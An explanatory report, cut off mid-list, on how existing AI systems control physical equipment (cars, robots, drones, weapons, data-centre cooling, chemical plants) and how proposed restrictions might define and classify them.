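# AI systems that already control physical equipment, and how new restrictions would treat them

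## What it means for an AI to control something physical

An AI controls something physical when its output moves part of a machine, such as a valve, brake or motor, without a person having to carry out the order. Machine-learning software already does this in cars, industrial plants, insulin pumps and robots. Some laws and proposals would limit what AI may do in the physical world. Whoever drafts such a rule has to define which machines it covers, then decide whether those already running should be exempted, changed by their owners or switched off.

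Engineers classify most of this machinery as operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defined OT in a 2023 security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. Factory lines, building heating, transport systems and electronic door locks all count as OT, and none of them needs AI to work.

### The control loop

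A room's heating system can have a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Suppose the room is at 19 °C and its occupants want 21 °C. The sensor, a thermometer, measures the temperature and passes the reading to the controller, the hardware or software that works out what signal to send next. The controller compares the reading with the target, or set point, of 21 °C, finds that the room is 2 °C too cold, and signals a motorised valve on the radiator. The valve is the actuator, the part that turns a signal into a physical effect.

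Suppose (the figures are invented) that the radiator gives off 2,000 watts with the valve fully open, that it is 5 °C outside, and that the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than outside. A simple rule opens the valve by 50% for each degree the room is below its 21 °C target. At 19 °C, the valve is fully open and the room loses 1,400 watts, so the surplus of 600 watts warms it. As the room warms, the shortfall shrinks and the valve starts to close, so under this rule alone the temperature never reaches 21 °C. It settles at about 19.5 °C, with the valve about 73% open and roughly 1,450 watts flowing each way. Engineers fix this by adding a second term to the rule, which keeps growing as long as any shortfall remains. This term brings the valve to 80% open, where the radiator supplies the 1,600 watts the room loses at 21 °C and the temperature holds steady.

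Feedback is the return of the measured result to the controller, and closed-loop control uses feedback without waiting for a person. This lets the system adjust when conditions change. If the temperature outside drops to 2 °C, the room needs 1,900 watts to stay at 21 °C, and the closed loop opens the valve to 95% without any information about the weather. An open-loop system, which in NIST's terms follows established settings, would leave the valve at 80%, and the room would cool to 18 °C. In manual mode, a person has to adjust the valve.

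No one approves each valve movement in a closed loop, and often no one could do so fast enough. NIST says these loops have cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and that people may not be able to meet the timing requirements reliably. A law that required a person to approve every actuator movement would rule out the faster loops, whether or not AI controlled them.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

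An engineer chose the numbers in the heating rule, and anyone who reads it can work out what the valve will do at 19.3 °C. A learned controller can use the same thermometer and valve, but its rule comes from training, either on records of past operation or by trial and error. That rule is spread over a great many numerical weights that no engineer picked individually. Such a controller can use information the written rule ignores, such as the forecast or the number of people in the room, and it may well heat the room more cheaply. But the main way to find out what it will do at 19.3 °C on a wet Sunday is to run it.

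*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies, describes two problems that follow from this. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes and the incoming data stop resembling the training data. And when the model goes wrong, staff may struggle to find out why, which slows repair and audit. The agencies count hand-written automation such as ladder logic (the step-by-step switching programs of factory controllers) as AI, but they aim their advice at machine learning, large language models and AI agents because these raise harder safety questions.

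The legal definition of AI is close to the engineering one but not identical. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, exclude systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Yet they include expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge entered by specialists and need not have learned anything from data. They also exclude some very simple predictors that do use data, such as one that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. A model that no longer learns after it leaves the factory is still an AI system.

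The engineering distinction is more useful for physical control. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) describes symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, as fully predictable. Large rule bases do sometimes behave in ways their owners don't expect, but if the paper is right, an expert system controlling a boiler has more in common with the engineer's formula than with a neural network.

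### Degrees of authority

A learned model can have more or less power over the same radiator. An advisory system has the least. It displays "open the valve to 80%" on a screen, and a caretaker decides whether to do it. CISA gives an industrial example of a model that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment down for maintenance, but cannot write anything back.

A model with more authority changes set points within fixed limits. It may choose any target between 18 °C and 23 °C, while the engineer's formula still operates the valve. NIST describes nested loops like this, in which one loop supplies the set point for another. This is already control, because nobody approves each new target. It is fairly forgiving, because if the model crashes, the formula can keep using the last target or a default. It is less forgiving when the limits are wide, since a model that may pick any target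 from 0 °C to 40 °C can freeze the pipes or overheat the occupants without operating the valve itself.

A model has the most authority when it commands the actuator directly, in this case by sending the valve position. Its mistakes then reach the radiator as fast as the control loop runs. Removing the model leaves the valve without instructions unless the designer kept a fallback, meaning a person, older software or a simpler controller that can take over. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises limiting such control where no human is in the loop and making sure the process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

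AI that updates the control logic itself, which CISA also mentions, fits this ladder badly. A model that rewrites the heating formula sends no command to the valve, but its edit governs every later command until somebody finds it. Such edits seem to deserve at least as much care as direct commands.

According to CISA and other agencies, AI in industry mostly has little direct control over equipment. The agencies place it on the Purdue model, a standard map of a plant that runs from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they flag faults and forecast maintenance, while language models typically stay in the business layers. Some modern controllers, however, run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing or holding a process in a known safe state. The agencies describe typical practice and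 do not count systems.

### Independent safety layers

The heating system's boiler has a thermal switch that cuts the burner if the water passes, say, 95 °C, regardless of what the controller is doing. Designers fit dangerous machinery with devices like this. A hard limit caps a quantity, as the thermal switch does. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds, so that a burner cannot light before the pump runs, or a robot cannot move while its cage door is open. An emergency stop lets a person cut the power. Larger plants often have a separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and logic, whose only function is to bring the process to a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it alone without harm.

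These protections must be independent of the AI and its sensors. If the 95 °C limit is a line in the same program as the AI, or if the cut-out reads the same faulty thermometer, one failure disables both the control and the protection. CISA lists the risk that an attacker could manipulate an AI's data or software to bypass functional safety measures. The agencies also write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. So a model may have a place in running the boiler, but the thermal switch should remain a simple device with no AI in it.

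These layers matter to how much an AI controls because they determine the worst it can do. If a model directly commands the radiator valve behind a reliable cut-out, a bad failure means a cold room or a large bill. If the same model directly commands a boiler with no cut-out, it could burst the tank. The model has the same degree of authority in both cases, so a regulator who looks only at authority would treat the two installations alike.

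The layers guard only against hazards that someone foresaw. A switch that trips when a boiler overheats does nothing to stop pipes from freezing. Some machines also can't easily reach a safe state. A boiler can be turned off and left off, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has to be controlled until it reaches a safe place to stop.

### Hard cases

An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off in response, without anyone's approval. This is physical control in the full sense, but it isn't AI, because people wrote the thermostat's rule. A thermostat that learns the household's habits can count as AI, though not always in law. If it only averages last week's readings, the European Commission's exclusion for simple predictors might place it outside the legal definition.

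A welding arm that repeats a programmed path is in the same position as the thermostat, though it is stronger and more dangerous. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) puts machines of this type among classical robots, which have bodies but lack the autonomy and reasoning of newer AI agents. If the arm is given a camera and a neural network that finds the seam and shifts the path to meet it, a learned component helps determine where the torch goes, though the steel and motors are unchanged. CISA would call this installation "AI-enabled", but the agencies use that label for any OT system with at least one AI component. The label would equally cover a fixed-path arm with a learned maintenance forecast attached, even though the forecast doesn't shape the arm's movement.

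Advice that operators always accept is harder to classify. If a plant's staff have approved a thousand suggestions out of a thousand, the suggestions may have been good or the staff may have stopped reading them, and the record alone doesn't show which. Under the Commission's guidelines, recommendations become decisions once they are "automatically applied", so a system is still advisory, at least formally, if a person has to click "accept". The better test is whether that person could realistically refuse, which takes time, another way of seeing what the plant is doing, and the skill to run it differently. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes that skill, and suggests training staff to check the AI's output against alternative sensors or their own senses. If the operator can't realistically refuse, the click is a formality and the model in practice controls whatever the button controls,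 though this would be hard to prove from outside.

An AI without a body can control physical equipment if it is connected to it. Perlo and colleagues use chatbots as their example of AI without a body, and reserve "embodied AI" for systems grounded in the physical world that learn through perception and action. But a chatbot connected to a door lock can still let a stranger into the building. The motor that moves the bolt is an actuator, and NIST counts physical access control as operational technology. The chatbot has direct command of the lock unless the owner has to confirm each unlocking, for example on a phone, in which case it can only make requests.

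In the last case, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose model (one trained for many tasks rather than for one machine). According to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), by JPL, the laboratory that runs the mission, the model studied orbital images and slope data and laid out waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL engineers then tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, before they transmitted anything. JPL describes the route as planned without input from human route planners, but *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that the engineers made minor changes, including to a stretch between sand ripples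 that were clearer in ground-level pictures the model had not received.

That makes the model an adviser, since people could have rejected its plan. Nobody on Earth can steer the rover, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. The engineers approved a route, and the rover's onboard AutoNav software controlled its movements between waypoints, including how it avoided obstacles. A rule about "AI-driven rovers" would have to specify whether it covered the model that planned the route or the software that drove the rover along it.

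Legal definitions of AI rarely help to settle what counts as physical control. Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), part of the state's Right to Compute Act, covers any system based on machine learning that infers how to generate outputs, including decisions and "recommendations that can influence physical or virtual environments". A model that suggests 21 °C to a caretaker therefore meets the definition as fully as one that turns the heating valve, because the caretaker can act on the suggestion. The section also refers to a critical infrastructure facility "controlled by" an AI system but does not define "controlled". Montana's definition of AI and the EU's both closely follow the OECD's. Ludvigsen observes that the EU Act does not distinguish between systems that affect the physical world and those that affect only the digital one.

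Three questions do more of the sorting than the word "AI" can:

1. **Is the behaviour learned?** The part to look at is the one that shapes the signal to the actuator. A learned maintenance forecast in the office does not turn a hand-written pump controller into an AI.
2. **Can the system act without a person's approval?** Approval requires someone who could realistically refuse the action, or the plan that contains it, before it takes effect. A signature on the day of installation doesn't count.
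3. **Can something independent override it?** A cut-out, an interlock or a person at an emergency stop will do, provided the AI can neither block the override nor alter it.

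## Cars, robots, drones and weapons already under AI control

Trade bodies and transport regulators count many of the vehicles and robots that move by themselves, but they don't count how many use learned controllers. Their counts include driverless taxis as well as welding arms that follow a fixed path. Both act without anyone's approval, but only the taxis clearly run on learned behaviour.

### How a driverless car brakes for a pedestrian

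A driverless car runs a control loop, as a heating system does, but it repeats the loop many times a second and has far more software between the sensors and the actuators. Designs differ, and some developers now train a single large network to do most of the work. In the more traditional layout the steps are these:

1. Sensors survey the road. Cameras pick up colour and shape, and radar measures distance and speed. Lidar, which Waymo uses and Tesla does not, times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture.
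2. The car works out exactly where it is, usually by matching the sensor data to a stored map.
3. A neural network finds and labels the objects around the car, such as a parked van or a pedestrian, and estimates how fast each is moving.
4. Another model predicts where each object may go in the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each.
5. A planner compares possible paths for the car itself and picks one that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable.
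6. A controller turns that path into a steering angle and an amount of power or braking, and signals the actuators.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a car is doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead. If the software takes half a second to recognise the person and start braking, the car travels 7 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s² takes another 24 metres, since the braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The car stops about 9 metres short of the pedestrian. But if the software first misclassifies the pedestrian as a signpost and starts braking one second later, the car would need 5 metres more than it has to stop at the same deceleration. To avoid hitting the person, it would have to brake at slightly over 5 m/s² or steer around them.

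Self-driving cars use machine learning mostly for recognition and prediction. Planning combines learned models with written rules in proportions that vary by company, and the last step is often a formula not much more complex than the one that controls a radiator valve. The learned part may therefore only choose a path and a speed for simpler control loops to follow, much like a model that changes set points. But it is allowed to choose any lane and any legal speed, which gives it about as much power as if it controlled the brakes directly.

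The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination by typing in an address, but has no chance to approve or refuse each lane change.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers to the car. If a lorry has stopped in the lane with cones around it, for example, the car can stop and send them a query about whether the lane is closed. A staff member checks the camera images and answers or suggests a way round, and the onboard software decides whether it can safely follow the suggestion. This reverses the usual advisory system, in which software recommends and a person decides.

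Remote staff can't intervene fast enough to save the pedestrian. In the example, the car had 9 metres to spare, which it would cover in under two-thirds of a second. A person watching by video would probably need longer than that just to react, even with no delay on the mobile network.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars in California had 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state over the same period, so they needed help about once every 206 miles, and the rest of the time no one outside the car took part in its decisions.

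In remote driving, a person steers the car over a radio link and controls it for as long as the link holds. A law requiring "a human in the loop" for driverless cars would need to specify whether it meant a remote driver or an adviser, since an adviser in an office might satisfy the wording without being able to stop the car.

### How many vehicles drive themselves

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In October 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and its paid rides at more than half a million a week. Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but a Bloomberg breakdown by city, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), gives a similar total of at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, including more than 1,200 in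 San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

The most reliable ride figures come from California, because operators must file them with the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to Hubbard, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier, though rides for the full quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter.

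Ride counts leave out much of the driving that AI does. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles, or about 16 million, had no rider aboard because the cars were on their way to a pickup or had no ride assigned. AI controlled the cars on these miles just as it did on paid trips, but there was no passenger who could ask the car to pull over.

Waymo wants to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor. The plan may well slip, because it would mean adding more than 1,100 cars a month. If Waymo keeps to it, a cut-off date at the end of 2027 would leave five times as many existing Waymo cars for a new rule to address as one in October 2026.

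Tesla began offering autonomous rides only in 2025 and, as Stumpf notes, is not close to Waymo's scale. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Any worldwide total would be partly a guess, because some companies report vehicles while others report rides or miles, and some rides have a safety attendant on board.

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, a US developer, began hauling freight on Texas highways without a human driver in 2025. The software follows much the same steps as a taxi's, but a truck takes longer to stop. A loaded truck at 105 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² after the same half-second delay needs about 156 metres, five times the distance in the pedestrian example. Its sensors therefore have to detect hazards much further away. Stopping in its lane is also dangerous on a fast road.

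Driver assistance is a separate category from driverless cars. Millions of privately owned cars can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, and Tesla's supervised self-driving software can handle most of a journey, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when needed. In a driverless car, the software has to handle problems without a driver's help, or at least bring the car to a safe stop.

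Driver assistance is still physical control, because the software steers and brakes before the driver has approved anything, and the driver can only correct it afterwards. It differs from a driverless system in its fallback, which is an alert driver rather than backup equipment and more software. A rule that covered every AI able to steer a car would reach millions of family cars, while a rule limited to driverless cars would, for now, reach thousands of taxis.

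### Factory robots

Factory robots far outnumber driverless taxis. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in operation at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the figure seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China, almost 38,500 in the United States and 36,219 in Japan. The Federation, the industry's trade body, estimates how many robots are in use from sales figures it collects from nearly all suppliers, so the 5 million is less exact than the number installed.

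That count includes robots whether or not they use AI. The International Federation of Robotics uses the definition of an industrial robot from ISO, the international standards body, which is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". The axes are the directions in which the machine can move. A welding arm that repeats the same path meets this definition, and so does an arm with a camera and a neural network.

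Learned software has several uses in robotics, and only some affect how a robot moves. In a position paper on AI, the International Federation of Robotics lists object recognition, sorting, defect detection and predictive maintenance. An arm that picks loose parts out of a bin is under learned control if a network chooses where it grips, even though conventional software usually plans the path and drives the joints. Defect detection and predictive maintenance needn't change the arm's movement. The Federation describes reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns movements by trial and error, as "still emerging in industrial settings".

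No one appears to have published an estimate of what share of the 5 million use learned vision or control. The Federation doesn't give one, but it expects wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robotics to take another five to ten years, which suggests that the share today is modest. The nearest official figure is for companies. TechRound reports that 0.9% of EU businesses used AI for autonomous robots or vehicles in 2023. The EU's statistics office, as quoted in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, defines that category as technology that moves machines through "autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings". The percentage can't be converted into a number of robots, because a firm with one self-guiding floor cleaner counts as much as a carmaker with thousands of robot arms.

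If machine-learning systems controlled the movements of 1% of factory robots, that would be 50,000 machines, more than twelve times Waymo's taxi fleet. At 10%, it would be 500,000. Both percentages are hypothetical, but nothing published rules out either.

The count also misses changes made to robots after installation. Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026) explains that a robot is "reprogrammable" if software can change its functions without altering its physical parts. A factory could therefore add a camera and a software update to an arm it bought as ordinary automation in 2018, putting the arm under learned control without changing the total.

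At the 2025 rate, factories would take more than eight years to buy as many robots as they already have, so a rule that applied only to new robots would exempt most working robots for years. Those exempt robots could still receive learned software.

### Warehouses, farms and homes

The Federation also counts service robots used outside factories, from hospital delivery carts to vacuum cleaners. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a Federation release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, reports almost 250,000 sales to businesses in 2025. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of these, or 47%. The figures cover one year's sales by a sample of 238 suppliers, and the Federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. It also strongly discourages comparing reports from different years, because the sample changes. The number of service robots in use is therefore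 unknown.

Warehouse robots are probably the most common moving machines that run learned software. The International Federation of Robotics says logistics and warehousing are often cited as leading the use of AI in robotics, partly because warehouses are relatively controlled places. A mobile robot may combine laser and camera readings to map the building while working out its own position on the map, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). SLAM can run on hand-written geometry, with a learned component that recognises people or pallets. Older vehicles follow a magnetic strip or markers on the floor and need no learned software. Both kinds can appear in sales figures as transport robots.

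Pavement delivery robots work much like driverless cars. They detect the same kinds of obstacle and may call a remote operator when stuck, but they are light and travel at about walking pace. Most can reach a safe state by stopping.

Farm machines also vary in how much they rely on learning. A tractor that follows satellite-positioned lines across a field can steer itself with ordinary formulas. A sprayer that films the crop, recognises weeds with a neural network and opens a nozzle over each one is under learned control, even if a farmer drives the tractor that pulls it. Milking robots locate the cow's teats and attach the cups without anyone approving each attempt, and whether they use learned vision depends on the model. RoboticsTomorrow's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* gives the Federation's figure of close to 19,500 farm robots sold in 2024, with milking and cultivation robots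 accounting for most of that year's 6% fall. That figure may leave out self-steering tractors and smart sprayers, since buyers and sellers tend to think of them as farm equipment rather than robots.

Consumers bought almost 34.2 million household robots in 2025, nearly seven times the world's entire stock of factory robots. Many are vacuum cleaners, some of which use a camera to recognise cables and pet mess, while the cheapest turn when they bump into a wall. A broad rule on AI-controlled machines could cover millions of these without making anyone much safer. The word "robot" is also too broad to help drafters much. Deloitte, a consultancy, notes that it can mean anything from a dishwasher to a self-driving car.

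### Humanoids

Few humanoid robots are in use, although they get much of the attention. In its release, the Federation puts 2025 sales of full-size models (taller than 140 cm) at about 7,000. It describes these robots as intended for commercial and professional work "beyond R&D and entertainment".

That description is hard to reconcile with what the Federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters. She said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers, among the keenest early buyers, had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. The 7,000 figure is therefore better evidence of how many humanoids were bought than of how many were working. It also excludes consumer and military humanoids.

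Under the Federation's criteria, as Reuters reports them, a humanoid must look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though it need not have legs. Yet according to the release, most current uses are specialised and often require a person to operate the robot remotely. The same robot may be partly autonomous and partly operated by a person. A remote worker can guide the hands while learned software keeps the robot upright, making small corrections at the ankles and knees too quickly for anyone to approve. A regulator would do better to ask separately whether AI controls the hands and the balance than to ask whether it controls the robot as a whole.

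The usual emergency stop, which cuts the power, is also a poor fit for humanoid robots. An arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints when it loses power, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person who pressed the button.

Bank of America's research arm expects 90,000 shipments in 2026, according to Reuters, while Deloitte expects about 15,000 for industrial use. The estimates cover different markets, but that seems unlikely to explain the sixfold gap. The Federation does not expect mass adoption in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

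### Drones and weapons

Most drones are still controlled manually, according to Deloitte, though many now use AI to navigate and avoid obstacles. In many civilian uses, software handles the easier task of flying the drone to the site, and a person then takes over for the inspection or survey. A drone that only flies between preset GPS coordinates is automated but doesn't use AI.

In attack drones with automatic final guidance, a person flies the drone by video and marks a target, and onboard software steers the last stretch. This lets the attack continue if jamming cuts the radio link, which is one reason the technique spread during the war in Ukraine. Some of these systems use hand-written rules to follow the target by comparing patches of one video frame with the next. Others use a neural network to recognise the target vehicle. An observer could not easily tell the two kinds apart, and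 a software update could turn one into the other.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship defence gun in service since 1980, uses radar to find fast objects coming towards the ship and classifies them as threats based on their speed and heading. In automatic mode it fires without waiting for an order, then tracks both its own shells and the target to correct its aim. A missile at 300 metres a second covers its last 3 kilometres in ten seconds, so a crew has little time to decide whether to fire. The crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on and can stop the gun. Like a thermostat, the original system had full control of its equipment but followed logic written by engineers and did not learn.

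US defence policy classifies weapons by what they do. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. By those definitions, a decades-old gun that selects and fires at targets itself in automatic mode is autonomous, while a new drone that uses a neural network to follow a target its pilot picked is semi-autonomous. A rule on "AI weapons" could therefore cover quite different weapons from a rule on "autonomous weapons".

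Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, are harder to classify. Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the source. A commander approves the area and the type of target but doesn't see the particular radar before the attack. If approval of a plan has to include a realistic chance to refuse the action within it, the commander's approval seems insufficient, though a military lawyer might argue that choosing a narrow area and a short search time is itself a decision about the target.

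Armed forces rarely publish how many of these weapons they hold or which software each one runs.

### How the totals change with the definition

Counting only Waymo's driverless cars gives about 4,000 machines. Adding every factory robot and one year's sales of household robots gives over 39 million. That total mixes machines in use with annual sales and leaves out driver assistance. The table applies the three classifying questions to typical machines of each class.

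| Class | Number | Date | Learned behaviour? | Acts without approval? | Independent override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | About 4,000 in use | October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly: onboard backups, but remote staff are too slow for emergencies |
| Other driverless taxis and trucks | No reliable total | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly; varies by operator |
| Cars with driver assistance | Millions; no exact count | 2026 | Often | Yes | Yes, an alert driver |
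| Factory robots | About 5 million in use | 2025 | Some; share unknown | Yes | Usually: cage interlocks and emergency stops |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 sold (sample) | 2025 | Varies | Yes | Usually an emergency stop |
| Farm robots | Close to 19,500 sold (sample) | 2024 | Varies | Yes | Usually an emergency stop |
| Household robots | Almost 34.2 million sold (sample) | 2025 | Varies | Yes | Yes, the owner can switch it off |
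| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold | 2025 | Usually, at least for balance | Partly: a person often guides the task | Emergency stop, with a risk of falling |
| Civilian drones | No reliable total | 2026 | Varies | Mostly no | Usually the pilot, while the link holds |
| Ship defence guns | No public total | In service since 1980 | Mostly no | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, the crew |
| Loitering munitions that seek radar | No public total | 2026 | Mostly no | Yes, within an approved area | Varies by model |
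| Drones with automatic final guidance | No public total | 2026 | Some | No: a person picks the target | Often none once the link is lost |

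## AI control of plants, buildings, power grids and medical devices

Learned controllers also run equipment that stays in one place, such as the fans in a data centre or the valves in a chemical plant. They are usually software added to a control system the owner already has, so sales figures like those for robots don't count them. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own successes, although some explain what the AI is allowed to change and what takes over when it stops.

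### Data-centre cooling

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a data centre removes with chillers, pumps and fans. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a model that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google let the software apply the settings directly at several data centres.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a loop that runs every five minutes:

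1. The system sends readings from thousands of sensors to a model in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and any that break the operators' safety limits, then picks the combination that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a second set of limits and carries it out.

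Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the site's hand-written rules take over. The system also switches to a neutral state automatically if it breaks a safety limit. Turning off the AI should therefore raise the electricity bill without overheating the servers.

The operators prompted the move from advice to control by telling the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The same pressure to automate probably exists wherever a system gives good advice every few minutes.

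Direct control cut the energy used for cooling by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later, compared with Google's historical baseline. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives a saving of around 40% for the earlier advisory version. Google deliberately confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions when it took over, so the lower figures don't show that people did better than the software. The figures are Google's own and cover only cooling. If cooling took 10 of a site's 100 megawatts (invented figures), a 30% cut would save 3% of the site's electricity.

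Other owners can now buy similar software. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells machine-learning software that controls data-centre cooling. In 2025 Trane, a large maker of heating and cooling equipment, bought BrainBox AI, whose software adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. We can't tell from either fact how many buildings run this way.

### A distillation column in Japan

The most detailed industrial case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and ENEOS Materials took it over in April 2022.

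Much of the plant already ran automatically. Its basic loops used PID control, the family of formulas that includes the heating rule with its second term, and advanced process control (APC) chose their set points using a mathematical model of the process. Neither could manage this column well, because rain or a sudden change in air temperature disturbed it. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI. They aimed to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam.

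Yokogawa trained its controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator, where mistakes do no damage. The software gets a score for each valve movement it tries, so engineers shape its behaviour largely through the scoring rule. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the controller loses one point for each 1% the level is off target and one for each tonne of steam it uses per hour. Keeping the level 1% off target with 10 tonnes of steam loses 11 points, while letting it drift 4% off with 6 tonnes loses only 10, so training favours the larger error. If the engineers deduct two points for each 1% instead, the losses become 12 and 14, and training favours staying closer to the target.

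The companies then checked the model against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. For six months the model only gave advice, and operators typed in the valve settings they accepted. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while people only monitored it. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. The controller has now been in use for more than four years.

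This AI controls the valves directly, within limits that engineers wrote as rules. It works within 5% of the target level. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary control. An ENEOS Materials manager told Yokogawa's user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The 15-minute interval between valve movements applies to the people the AI replaced, and the published accounts don't give the AI's interval.

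The companies, which both had reasons to present the project well, say the controller used about 40% less steam and made no substandard product during the 35 days. The steam saving is relative to manual operation, not to a better conventional controller. ENEOS Materials also picked this column because ordinary automation had failed there, so the result is weak evidence about the many loops where PID works. The 2023 announcement stresses that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, but Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a modified, more stable version took over in April 2022. If so, the original model directly controlled the column for only the 35 days, and most of the year-long record belongs to its successor.

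The fallback is weaker than Google's. Without the AI, operators must adjust two of this column's valves every 15 minutes, which they can do only while they remember how. One staff member recalls that operators phoned him during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Those operators had recent practice, but staff hired since 2022 may have none, and the company cited the retirement of experienced workers as part of the background to the project.

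### Refineries and gas plants

ENEOS, the oil company that bought the rubber business, developed a larger learned controller with the AI company Preferred Networks and runs it at its Kawasaki refinery. The controller operates the atmospheric distillation unit, which heats crude oil and separates it into the streams that become petrol, diesel and other products. Continuous operation began in January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). The unit has 930 sensors, and the AI monitors 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves at once. Its hardest task is keeping the unit steady when the refinery switches crude oils.

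A separate AI system has run a butadiene unit at the same site since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both as in regular operation.

The companies say the crude unit runs more stably and efficiently than it did under manual operation, but their announcement doesn't include a percentage improvement, the limits on the AI, or what takes over if it fails. The missing safety details matter more here than at Yokkaichi because the crude unit feeds much of the rest of the refinery.

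In a newer case, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated controllers were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They are based on the same learning method as the Yokkaichi controller. Acid gas removal washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas with a chemical called an amine, then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less electricity, though the detailed evaluation was still under way.

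Hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous, so a failure at Fadhili could in principle do far more harm than a cooling failure in a data centre. How much more harm it could do depends on the plant's independent protections, which the announcement mentions only in general terms.

### Power grids

Grid operators automated much of their work decades ago, mostly without machine learning. Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, and a mismatch shows up as a change in frequency. On a 50 Hz grid, the frequency drops below 50 when demand exceeds supply. Several loops correct this at different speeds:

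- **Within seconds**, governors at power stations let more steam or water into the turbines in proportion to the drop.
- **Every few seconds**, a central program sends new set points to selected power stations to bring the frequency back to target.
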